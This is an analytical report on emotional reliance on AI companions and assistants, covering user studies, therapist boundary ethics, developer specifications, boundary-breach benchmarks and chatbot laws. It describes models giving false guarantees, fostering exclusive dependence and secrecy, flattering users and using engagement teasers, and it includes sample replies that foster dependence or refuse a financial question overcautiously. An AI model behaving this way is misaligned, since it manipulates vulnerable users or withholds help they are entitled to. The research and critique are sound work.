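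Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. Annotators marked 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, which the paper defines as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They separately marked harms that arose from the relationship with the AI.

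At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%, or 12 conversations. The first figure is less worrying than it sounds because the most common behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, included asking one to tell a story about its "life as a spy". Signs closer to dependence were rare. Users said in five conversations that they didn't need to talk to anyone else, and the annotators found compulsive returning only once.

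A few people accounted for most of the behaviours. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages marked for overreliance, so an average doesn't describe the people most at risk well. The harms were mostly distress, anger and other painful feelings. One person told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and when it replied with a question about their name, they demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once".

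In 13 conversations, users gave the AI authority over an emotional judgment, such as whether they were overthinking a problem in their relationship. Deferring in this way matters more for undue influence than affection does, because someone can be fond of a chatbot and still decide for themselves. The harms included two cases in which users came to trust their own judgment less.

The sample probably misses slow changes. The researchers had histories from 130 people before setting aside the role-play, but only 63 of these had usable timestamps, and half of those covered less than about three hours. The study also treats dependency as both a behaviour and a harm, so the two categories overlap more than Nguyen and colleagues intended.

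### Grief after an update

A company can change or end a user's valued relationship with a chatbot, often without asking the user. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied reactions to two such changes by analysing 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

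The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users in both forums described losing someone, saying that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

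Some of the anger would have followed any unwelcome change to a product, particularly a paid one. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are also likely to be unusually keen users, and their wording is not enough to diagnose them. But people who complain that a product has got worse don't usually say it has become someone else.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' reactions to such a loss varied with whom or what they held responsible, how final the loss seemed, and how human they considered the companion. In another study by De Freitas, reported by Harvard D3, Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant felt closer to people.

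De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security, and he does not regard it as a problem in itself. Grief can follow the loss of something good, so it shows attachment but not necessarily harm. He worries that attached users become vulnerable to a company's decisions. Companies can face a dilemma, since making GPT-5 less sycophantic was probably good for many of the users who missed the flattery.

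### Whether people are addicted

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some people become addicted to chatbots. They distinguish escapist role-play, companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people can't stop asking questions. Someone could develop the third type with an ordinary assistant without ever confiding in it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the study looked for six components of addiction in 334 Reddit posts. Such posts can show what losing control feels like, but they aren't clinical diagnoses.

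Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, warn against calling intensive or habitual chatbot use an addiction. They note that researchers had already produced at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control. They also note that earlier technologies often caused similar alarm when they were new.

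Their worry about scales is well founded. In an earlier satirical study, Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded questionnaires on social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends. Under the usual scoring rules, 69% of people were classified as addicted to their friends. A chatbot scale with items about often thinking about ChatGPT, or feeling better after using it, could similarly misclassify someone who uses it all day at work.

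*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which uses a dependence scale, likewise cautions that a high score doesn't necessarily mean addiction or harm. Headline figures can therefore mislead. For example, a survey described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found "light to moderate dependence" in 76% of 1,000 users, but that group might include many people who simply find chatbots useful.

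*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes some studies that treat excessive attachment as a form of addiction and others that treat a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. The word "attachment" also calls for caution because, for example, feeling sad when a month of conversations ends need not mean that a person turns to the AI for security as they would to a parent or partner.

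Nobody has established how many people are addicted to chatbots, or whether addiction is the best description of their difficulties. Some people may find it hard to leave mainly because a companion app pressures them to stay. But people can have a serious problem even though there is no good scale to measure it. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old mother who considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Her need for help shows that she was having trouble stopping, though a clinician would need to know much more before diagnosing an addiction.

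### Relief from loneliness

Many users say that chatbots make them less lonely, and some experiments support this. In 2024 De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* cites a study in which some students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reported feeling supported and less lonely. That could be a considerable benefit for someone who has nobody else to talk to late at night.

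The same users can report both relief and trouble stopping. *Human 2.0?* describes interviews with 21 Replika users in which relief from loneliness and the risk of addiction were both main themes. A chatbot may reduce loneliness in an experiment that measures it just after a conversation. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which measured it before and after a month, relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to loneliness and social connection, even though people felt better after talking to them.

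These results are compatible if the relief is real but doesn't last. Ruth might feel calmer for an hour after writing to her assistant and be just as lonely the next evening. The relief would give her a good reason to write again. Because it came every time, she might not notice for months that she wasn't getting less lonely.

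## Professional boundaries and the reasons for them

Therapists have long dealt with clients who grow attached to them, defer to them and tell them things that would make the clients easy to exploit. In response, their professions set boundaries, or limits on how a helper behaves towards a client. Some of the reasons for these limits depend on the helper being human, but others would apply to any helper that people confide in.

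### Crossings and violations

The psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard gave the standard account in their 1993 paper *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice*. "Boundary crossing" is their neutral term for a departure from a professional's usual role. A boundary violation is a crossing that harms or exploits the client, so the same act can be harmless with one client and a violation with another.

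In one example of a boundary crossing, an analyst went to the funeral of a patient's first child. He had earlier agreed to attend the patient's wedding but stayed away after deciding that his presence would be a distraction. The patient found both decisions supportive.

In a clear violation, a patient began returning her therapist's library books as a favour. When she fell behind with her bills, the therapist suggested that she clean the office once a week in part payment. She also collected the therapist's lunch before each session.

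Some boundary violations look kind. A therapist offered a crying client a tissue from a hand-tooled leather case, then impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as an unconscious bribe to head off the anger behind the client's tears.

Therapists disagree about phone calls between sessions, particularly with patients who have borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves intense fear of abandonment. Some think the calls are necessary because these patients can't hold on to a comforting memory of the therapist, and may harm themselves when they panic. Others think the calls undermine treatment, and get patients to agree at the outset to phone only in an emergency. Gutheil and Gabbard think the answer depends partly on whether the therapy aims mainly to support the patient or to build insight.

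It also matters whether the therapist and patient can talk about what happened. *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (Gutheil and Gabbard, 1998) describes a therapist who blurted out that she was going to visit her sick mother. Her patient left looking worried. When she raised it after her week away, he said that his own mother had always confided her problems to him, and the slip became useful material for the therapy.

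### What the codes require

In the United States, the main code for psychologists is the American Psychological Association's (APA) *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). APA published a draft replacement in December 2024, and APA (2025) reported receiving more than 2,650 comments on it. The programme for its August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still described the revision as under way. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy has finished revising its own code, the *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), which took effect in November.

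The codes mostly state rules without defending them, so the reasons have to come largely from clinical writing and common sense.

Psychologists may practise only in areas for which their education, training or experience has prepared them. Clients can't easily tell good treatment from bad, so they have to trust that the psychologist is competent. When no suitable service is available, APA allows a psychologist with closely related training to treat the person while working to acquire the missing skills, so that the person is not left without help. A psychologist who uses methods that are not yet established must tell the client so and explain the risks and alternatives.

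A multiple relationship arises when a psychologist is also, for example, the client's business partner. A therapist who owns half of a client's shop can't advise her impartially about selling it, and she may hesitate to dispute the accounts with someone who knows about her breakdown. The APA forbids only those multiple relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's work or to risk exploitation or harm. The BACP has a similar rule.

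Both codes forbid therapists to take advantage of clients, who have less power in the relationship. The APA bans sex with current clients, and with former clients for at least two years. After that, it allows exceptions only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist has to show that there was no exploitation. The rule extends beyond the last session partly because of transference, since feelings that began in much older relationships may not end when the therapy does. Clients sometimes ask for or provoke a violation, but keeping the boundary is always the clinician's job because, as *This Couldn't Happen to Me* points out, clients haven't agreed to any code.

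Therapists have their own needs, and a lonely one may let sessions run long because he enjoys the company. People are also bad at telling when their own judgment is clouded. The APA expects psychologists whose personal problems might interfere with their work to seek advice and consider whether to limit or stop working. The BACP also requires regular supervision by someone other than the practitioner's manager.

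The rules on confidentiality reflect how one-sided the disclosure is. A therapist learns things that could seriously harm a client if they got out, while the client learns little comparable about the therapist. Both codes require practitioners to explain the limits of confidentiality, and the APA's code normally calls for this at the outset. Psychologists may disclose confidential information without consent when the law requires it, or when the law permits it for a purpose such as protecting the client or someone else from harm.

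Neither code has a specific rule on therapists' disclosures about themselves, so this is a matter of clinical judgment. Gutheil and Gabbard think a client can benefit from hearing that the therapist has felt similar pain. But they advise against sharing details of the therapist's finances, fantasies or family troubles, which can burden the client and reverse the roles. In their 1998 article, they approve of an older therapist talking about his favourite team with a 19-year-old patient who finds it hard to speak, because the disclosure serves the patient.

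Therapy needs to end carefully because clients may feel abandoned if their therapist disappears. Under the APA's code, psychologists end therapy when it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it. Where possible, they first discuss the ending with the client and suggest other sources of help. The BACP requires practitioners to give reasonable notice of planned breaks and to have a "clinical will" that names someone to contact clients if the practitioner dies.

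### Stricter rules about money

Under the APA code's standard on conflicts of interest, psychologists judge whether an outside interest could reasonably be expected to impair their work. The rules in some other professions leave less to judgment.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who wants to do business with a client must offer fair terms in writing, advise the client in writing to consult another lawyer, and get signed consent. One lawyer's conflict of interest usually disqualifies the whole firm. The Stark Law, a US federal law, generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients to businesses in which the doctors have a financial interest for services such as laboratory tests. A doctor can break this law without meaning to profit. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission on the retail investments they recommend.

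These rules are easier to apply to a machine because they don't require anyone to establish what the adviser was thinking. If Britain's ban covered loans recommended by AI assistants, a developer could not take 2% of Ruth's $60,000, even if it openly disclosed the fee.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

The strongest evidence of harm concerns sex between therapists and patients. In 1991 Kenneth Pope and Valerie Vetter published a survey of psychologists who had between them seen 958 patients who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. The psychologists thought that about 90% had been harmed, and reported that 14% had attempted suicide. Few people doubt that such sex does a great deal of damage, but these figures can't show exactly how much, because the sample leaves out anyone who never went back to therapy and many of the patients had been vulnerable beforehand.

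The evidence on lesser violations is much weaker. Looking back at cases that ended badly, Gutheil and Gabbard describe a "slippery slope" on which a therapist moves from first names to personal chat, then to hugs, lunches, dinners and finally sex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 therapists sometimes chat about their own lives, and that the only therapists who later have sex with a client are 10 of those 400. Every offender would have chatted first, but 97.5% of the therapists who chatted would never offend. Gutheil and Gabbard recognise this problem. They complain that courts and licensing boards treat minor crossings as proof of sexual misconduct, and they call for empirical study.

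Marna Barrett and Jeffrey Berman tested limited self-disclosure by therapists in a study published in 2001. Each of 18 trainee therapists disclosed more than usual to one client and refrained with another. The clients who heard more reported less distress from their symptoms and liked their therapist better. With only 36 clients, the study was too small to be conclusive. Jennifer Henretty and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 53 studies also found that disclosure had a favourable effect overall, but many of those studies measured people's impressions of a counsellor rather than whether anyone recovered.

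### The case against rigid boundaries

The psychologist Arnold Lazarus argued in 1994 that fear of lawsuits was making therapists cold. He had played tennis and shared meals with some of his clients, and he thought it was a serious ethical failure for therapists to put reducing their legal risk before treating people humanely. In a 2002 book, Lazarus and Ofer Zur added that therapists in small towns, military bases and deaf communities can't avoid knowing their clients in other roles. A rule that treats all such contact as suspect reflects the circumstances of therapists in large cities.

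Kroll (2001) also thought the profession had "unnecessarily and unhelpfully expanded" the concept of boundaries. By then even Gutheil and Gabbard thought the reaction had gone too far. Their 1998 article describes an internist whose patient sobbed in his office about several deaths in her family. He phoned her at home that evening to see if she was all right, and she reported him to the licensing board for calling. In another case, a board judged a case manager by the standards of a psychoanalyst, although the job was to take patients to appointments and help with practical problems.

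Customs also differ. An analyst from Vienna, where helping a woman with her coat was ordinary politeness, did this for a young patient in the American Midwest. She had developed erotic feelings for him that she hadn't dared to mention, and she felt as if he were about to undress her. He noticed her discomfort, asked about it and didn't do it again.

The critics are right that context matters, and a therapist who pushed away a mother whose son had just died would harm her. But a therapist who is losing perspective may also feel that an exception is humane. This is a good reason to discuss unusual steps with a colleague, but not to ban them.

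An assistant can be rigid too. If Ruth mentioned a panic attack, replying with only a helpline number would protect the assistant's developer without helping her.

### Which reasons apply to an AI assistant

The table sets each norm against the main reason for it in human practice.

| Norm | Reason | Does the reason apply to an AI assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Clients can't easily judge the quality of help | Yes. Fluent answers make it harder still, and the assistant has no licence |
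| Avoiding harmful multiple relationships | A second role can cloud the helper's judgment and make it harder for the client to refuse | Partly. The model has no stake in the client's affairs, but trust gained in one role carries over to another |
| No exploitation | The helper has more power, and needs of their own | Yes, but the needs are the developer's |
| No sexual relationship | Transference, unequal power and the therapist's desires | Partly. The model has no such desires, but the user may still be vulnerable |
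| Confidentiality, with stated limits | Disclosure goes one way and could damage the client | Yes. The record may also be word for word |
| Little self-disclosure | The helper's troubles can burden the client and reverse the roles | Yes for invented troubles, but not for facts about how the system works |
| Limits on time and contact | The client benefits from structure, and the helper needs rest | Partly. Only the client's reason remains |
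| Supervision | Helpers may not notice that their judgment is clouded | Yes, although the model's judgment goes wrong for different reasons |
| Planned endings | Clients may feel abandoned | Yes, when a company withdraws or changes a model |

A model doesn't need Ruth's company or her money, so it lacks the worst motives for violating boundaries. Its developer may still gain if she keeps talking, much as a therapist gains from being fully booked. But a therapist has obligations that don't come from an employer. AAMFT (2026), the code of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, still binds therapists when an organisation they work for makes conflicting demands. A model's standards come from the same company whose demands may conflict with them. Rules for the model therefore can't replace rules for the company, just as a law firm can have a conflict of interest even when the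 lawyer on the case has no personal stake.

The APA's ethics code bars psychologists from asking current therapy clients for testimonials, and groups these clients with other people who are vulnerable to undue influence. The rule bears on how companies use ratings from users to train models. A thumbs-up isn't a testimonial, and users can ignore a button more easily than clients can refuse their therapist. But if a client's praise is too unreliable to help the public choose a therapist, a distressed user's praise is a doubtful guide to how an assistant should behave.

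A model's judgment can be clouded even if it has no feelings. The therapist with the leather case was trying to avoid a client's anger, and a model trained on ratings can acquire a similar habit of soothing people, with no supervisor to notice. A company can review conversations, but that reduces users' privacy. Removing identifying details would partly address this problem, as psychologists normally do under APA's rule for consultations when they discuss a case with a colleague.

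BACP's new framework covers AI only as a tool for practitioners. Practitioners must get a client's informed consent before entering personal data, and may not let the software make their decisions. These rules don't apply to an assistant that a client consults alone.

An assistant that answers at any hour changes the dispute about phone calls, because it gives every user unlimited contact between sessions without anyone having considered whether this suits them. A therapist who accepts late calls knows the patient's history and can ask why the calls are becoming more frequent. Closing an assistant at night would be a poor remedy, because someone having a panic attack at three in the morning may have nobody else to turn to. But the reason for limiting calls still matters once that person's reliance has become dependence.

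Multiple roles are harder to avoid, because a general-purpose assistant is built to fill them. Ruth's assistant acts as her clerk, confidant and financial adviser. Separating these roles would keep her personal disclosures from influencing the financial advice, but the advice could then also miss relevant information about her housing from the clerical work. The APA's test is whether a combination of roles is likely to impair the work or cause harm, which suits this case better than a ban. The test would also apply to the developer, which has a second role if it sells advertising alongside the advice.

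Endings should also be specific to a role. Ruth may stop benefiting from nightly conversations about her marriage while she still needs help with forms, in which case only the conversations about her marriage should end.

Like AI assistants, therapists who see clients alone usually hear only one side of a story, because they rarely meet the family members a client describes. They can watch the client's face and are trained to notice what people leave out, but they also take sides. Therapists and AI assistants therefore have the same reason to be cautious about judging people they haven't heard from.

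The larger difference is scale. A therapist who goes to a funeral makes an exception for one patient, but a model's habit affects everyone who uses it. Suppose a phrase such as "I'm always here for you" comforts 99 lonely people in 100 and makes the other one more dependent. A therapist with 40 clients might use it for years without seeing any harm, but a service with 10 million lonely users would harm 100,000. But a company with that many users could also test its boundaries in a way the professions have never been able to test most of their own rules. It could randomly assign consenting users to versions of an assistant with different boundaries and see who was better off months later.

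## Boundary norms as model behaviour

A company can test a boundary only if it has described the boundary as conduct that a reader could recognise in a conversation. "Be professional" is too vague, because two people reading the same transcript could easily disagree about whether the model had complied. They would probably agree on whether the model had told a user that nobody else understood them.

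### Norms as sentences

The table turns five of the norms that carry over from therapy into things an assistant might write to Ruth.

| Norm | A reply that keeps it | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State the limits of competence | "I haven't seen the firm's accounts, so I can't tell you whether it will survive." | "Don't worry, his firm will recover." |
| Claim no human past or exclusive bond | "Many people find it hard to say no to a relative." | "My father was just the same. Nobody else understands you as I do." |
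| Promise only what the service can deliver | "You can write here tonight if you can't sleep." | "I'll always be here for you." |
| Support other relationships | "Is there a friend you could ring after you've seen the lawyer?" | "You don't have to explain yourself to them. You have me." |
| Return value judgments to the user | "How would you feel if he never paid it back?" | "Your brother is toxic. Cut him off." |

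Context still matters. If Ruth asked for a short story about a woman who can't please her father, the narrator could have a difficult father too, because Ruth would know it was fiction.

Therapists also give notice before they stop seeing a client. With an assistant, this duty falls on the company, which decides when to withdraw a model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before withdrawing o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. It gave 15 days for GPT-4o, which many users had already mourned when GPT-5 replaced it as the default. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. Users kept their history, but someone who returned to an old conversation would find a different model answering.

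### Two answers about the loan

Suppose Ruth asks again whether to lend her brother the $60,000. An answer that keeps to these norms might read:

"I wouldn't lend him all of it. You may need the money for housing within the year, and in January you told me you wanted to be financially independent. I've only heard about the firm from you, so I can't judge whether he could repay it. If you do lend him something, your lawyer could draw up an agreement. How much helping him matters to you is up to you. If he can wait a few days, it could help to talk to someone who knows you both. I can help you work out what you could afford to lose."

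The answer gives Ruth a recommendation but leaves her to make the value judgment about what helping her brother is worth, which no adviser could calculate. It also slows her down a little. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* suggests questioning whether someone should make an unusually consequential decision quickly, alone or with the information they have, but it treats answering the question the person asked as the main job.

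An assistant could apply the same norms badly:

"As an AI, I can't advise on financial or family matters, and only you can decide what is right for you. Since you have a history of panic attacks, you may want to contact a mental health professional. It isn't healthy to depend on me for decisions like this. I'd encourage you to talk to your family instead."

Every sentence in the answer resembles one of the norms, but the answer is useless to her. It leaves out her housing, which is in the memory profile. It brings up her panic attacks for no good reason, and she may regret having mentioned them. It sends her to her family, which includes the brother who wants the money and the father who thinks she is careless with it. Asking one question about a loan also isn't dependence.

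### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines "root-level" rules, which nobody can override, with defaults that users or developers can change. In October 2025 the company added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. A business that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model therefore can't override it.

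Other parts of the Model Spec tell models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the model's own agenda. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and more guidance on how models should relate to teenagers. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says that OpenAI intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that does users no good. In a small change consistent with that aim, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model in March 2026 to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which give people a reason to send another message.

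In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explains that the company doesn't give its assistant a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death because these would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. The company wants the assistant's default personality to be warm without trying to form an emotional bond with the user.

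Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone who asks for code but has no wish to learn programming might. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude should not be sycophantic or try to increase engagement for its own sake. It may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses. By that standard, Claude could remind Ruth of her fear of having nowhere to live, but not tell her that the loan would prove her father wrong.

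Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* mainly list outputs to avoid, such as instructions for suicide or eating disorders. Such a list can rule out a dangerous reply but is poorly suited to preventing reliance, which can build up over hundreds of harmless replies. Google has separately described "persona protections" for users under 18, which aim to prevent emotional dependence and to stop Gemini from simulating intimacy or expressing needs. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties also applies to adults.

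An outsider could check a transcript against OpenAI's rule more easily than against Anthropic's test, but Anthropic's test distinguishes better between kinds of reliance. The man with diabetes who plans his meals with an assistant would probably endorse his habit on reflection, while the office worker who can't send an email without having it checked might not. But a model has to guess what someone would think on reflection, and people who have become dependent may sincerely approve of their dependence. For example, Ruth could welcome her late-night conversations in April but regret them by October.

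These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and promises to be open about this in the reports it publishes with new models.

### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI calls this emotional reliance and, according to Search Engine Journal, uses the term for signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

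OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standard on emotional reliance by about 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 97% of the updated model's replies met the standard under automated grading, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-5. Clinicians judged that the updated model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o.

The improvement looks smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated ones, although the two comparisons used different older models. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on the sensitive conversations they reviewed. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and they measure what the model wrote, not whether anyone became less reliant on it. The estimate of 1.2 million also depends on people showing their attachment in what they write, so it might leave out someone who confides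 in ChatGPT every night but never mentions how they feel about it.

OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This should at least make it harder for the company to release another model like the flattering version of GPT-4o without noticing the problem.

### How well models keep their boundaries

In 2025 Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues worked with psychologists and trained peer counsellors to compare language models' replies with professional codes of conduct. They identified 15 ethical violations and grouped them under five headings: failing to adapt to the person's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and mishandling crises. Deceptive empathy includes phrases such as "I understand", which can suggest an experience the model hasn't had. The list shows what practitioners object to, but not how often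 each violation occurs in ordinary use.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted boundary breaches in conversations between 50 simulated patients and three models (Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat). Each conversation ended at the first breach, or after 20 turns if there was none. When the patients followed a fixed plan, the models breached a boundary in 87% of conversations, after an average of 9.2 turns. When the patients adapted to the model's replies, the rate was almost the same (88%), but the average fell to 4.6 turns.

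About half of the breaches were false guarantees, such as telling a patient they would definitely be fine. About a fifth involved taking on a professional's role, and 12% involved encouraging dependence or an exclusive relationship. In one conversation, Gemini agreed to hold a newly sober man accountable every night and to keep the arrangement just between the two of them. Direct medical advice was much rarer.

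A false guarantee can harm people with anxiety, even though it may sound like the mildest of these. Cheng and colleagues point out that repeated reassurance relieves panic or obsessive worry for a while but makes uncertainty harder to tolerate. Someone who asks every evening whether a lump is harmless may feel better each time and still need to ask again the next day.

An average of nine turns to the first breach is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim in the paper's title, which suggests that boundaries wear away during a conversation. If every reply had the same 10% chance of a breach, about 88% of conversations would contain one within 20 turns (1 − 0.9²⁰), and in those conversations the first would come around turn 7 on average. The observed average was later, so the risk probably rose as the conversations went on. But the patients' requests also became more demanding, which would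 have raised the risk even if the models' standards had stayed the same.

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that models often stop refusing suddenly. It tested nine models on 1,058 scenarios in Chinese, drawing on Chinese law and professional codes. In one example, a model first helps someone think about a relationship without deciding for them, but recommends ending it after more pressure. Among the longer conversations that ended in a violation, the most common pattern was a direct switch from at least partly refusing to doing what the user wanted. In other conversations, the change happened in stages.

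GPT-5.5 did best, with violations in 7% of first replies and in 31% of conversations by the fifteenth turn. ChatCounselor, a model built for mental health support, did worst, at 67% and 94%. Testing only first replies would have missed most of GPT-5.5's violations. The results also show that a model marketed for counselling is not necessarily safer than a general one.

These rates don't estimate how often models break such norms in everyday use, because the simulated users in both studies were trying to make the models fail. When Wang and colleagues had the simulated user choose its approach at random, instead of searching for the most effective one, the rate for the model Qwen3-32B fell from 56% to 31%. Models also judged the replies in both studies. In a sample of 100 conversations, Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts 87% of the time. Neither study tested human counsellors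 in the same conversations, so they don't show whether a person would have held out longer.

Models seem to keep boundaries much better when nobody is trying to break them. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated user on real conversations and had it play 500 different people in 20-turn conversations with 28 models. For boundaries and safety, the best models scored above 9.4 out of 10 and the worst scored 7.6. The models were weakest at helping users manage their emotions and at challenging them tactfully. Three models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom overall.

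The most common serious violation in CompanionBench was promising too much, which is consistent with the false guarantees in the study of simulated patients. But the benchmark leaves out acute crises, where boundaries matter most, and it has no human scores for comparison. It also treats deeper disclosure by the user as a sign that the model has earned trust. That is reasonable for a companion that gives good advice, but deep disclosure can also give the model more influence over the person.

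### Design measures

A company can also protect users through how it designs its product and trains and tests its models. Separating tone from judgment has some of the best experimental support among the measures that researchers and policymakers discuss. Training models to sound warm made them less accurate, but a warm tone did not by itself make flattering advice more persuasive. The danger therefore seems to lie mostly in what a warm model says, which a developer can test separately from its tone. For example, the developer could ask the model about Ruth's loan in a calm message and in a distressed one that gives the same facts. The answer to the distressed message can be gentler, but it should make the same recommendation.

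Letting users see and erase what an assistant remembers is useful mainly for accuracy and privacy. If Ruth could read her memory profile, she could add that her brother once repaid a loan in full. She would find it harder to notice that a note recorded her mistake about written agreements but omitted the assistant's correction. Summarising both sides of the conversation would help with that, since it greatly reduced such errors in tests. Erasing memories may do less for someone worried about becoming attached, because memory made no significant difference to how engaging or likeable people found a model in the month-long British trial.

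Training on longer-term outcomes addresses the problem of ratings given too early, for example before the appeal of a relationship-seeking manner has faded. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, but developers may be able to simulate them. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained models on feedback given after the evaluator had seen the simulated results of the advice. In tests based on shopping and similar consultations, people reached their goals more often with these models than with models trained on immediate ratings.

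This would be harder for personal advice. A simulation can show that a customer bought a television without the feature they wanted, but it can't reliably predict whether Ruth's brother will stop speaking to her. People also disagree about which outcomes are good. If Ruth lent the money, lost it and stayed close to her brother, she might still think she had made the right choice. Asking users months later would avoid some of the guesswork, but the company would have to track their private lives for longer.

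### Break reminders and chatbot laws

Legislators have favoured measures that are easier to specify, such as break reminders. California passed the best-known chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts products such as customer service bots and video game characters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, points out that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

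Under SB 243, a company must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours of continued use that they are talking to software and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

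Between January and July 2026, US states introduced around 100 chatbot bills and governors signed 16 of them, according to JCOTS. Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most proposals require chatbots to disclose regularly that they aren't human, to detect crises, and not to pose as licensed professionals. They also tend to include stricter rules for minors, some of which restrict manipulative design. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by the end of July, although the House had approved a bill that included break reminders for minors.

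Break reminders probably won't reach many people who are becoming dependent. Participants in the British trial talked to a model for only five to ten minutes a day but still grew sadder over the month about their conversations ending. Ruth could write to her assistant for an hour every night for a year without triggering a three-hour reminder, even if she were 16. A reminder based on changes in someone's use over several weeks would fit dependence better, but it would require closer monitoring.

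Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also do little for people who already know. Teenagers who posted about their attachment to chatbots often knew this and still felt guilt or grief. Telling people they are talking to an AI is most useful at the start, when they might otherwise think it is human. In the German closeness experiments, students who learned beforehand that their partner was an AI felt less close to it.

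JCOTS suggests that Virginia go further by requiring summaries of chatbot usage, a default version with limited sycophancy, and a way to leave without obstruction. It acknowledges that there is little evidence that design features cause harm across the population. The case for an easy exit is stronger than for most such measures, because experiments have shown that manipulative farewells keep people talking when they would rather stop.

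JCOTS also suggests that legislators could exempt chatbots that don't remember users from one conversation to the next. This would encourage companies to offer products without memory. But a chatbot without memory could still encourage dependence through the way it talks to users.

In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) divide chatbot rules into those that block access or content, those that address unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and those that hold companies to account. They compared the laws of California and New York, an Australian code, and OpenAI's own rules. They consider OpenAI's rules the most advanced on unhealthy relationships but weak on accountability and transparency, while Australia's code is strong on blocking and accountability. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to publish rules like OpenAI's and to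 let outsiders test whether their models follow them.

SB 243 would do almost nothing about Ruth's loan, because she is an adult who knows she is talking to software and she isn't suicidal. The law doesn't address an assistant's flattering advice about $60,000, so for now she depends mostly on the developer's own standards and whatever general law applies.

### Distress, paternalism and preference

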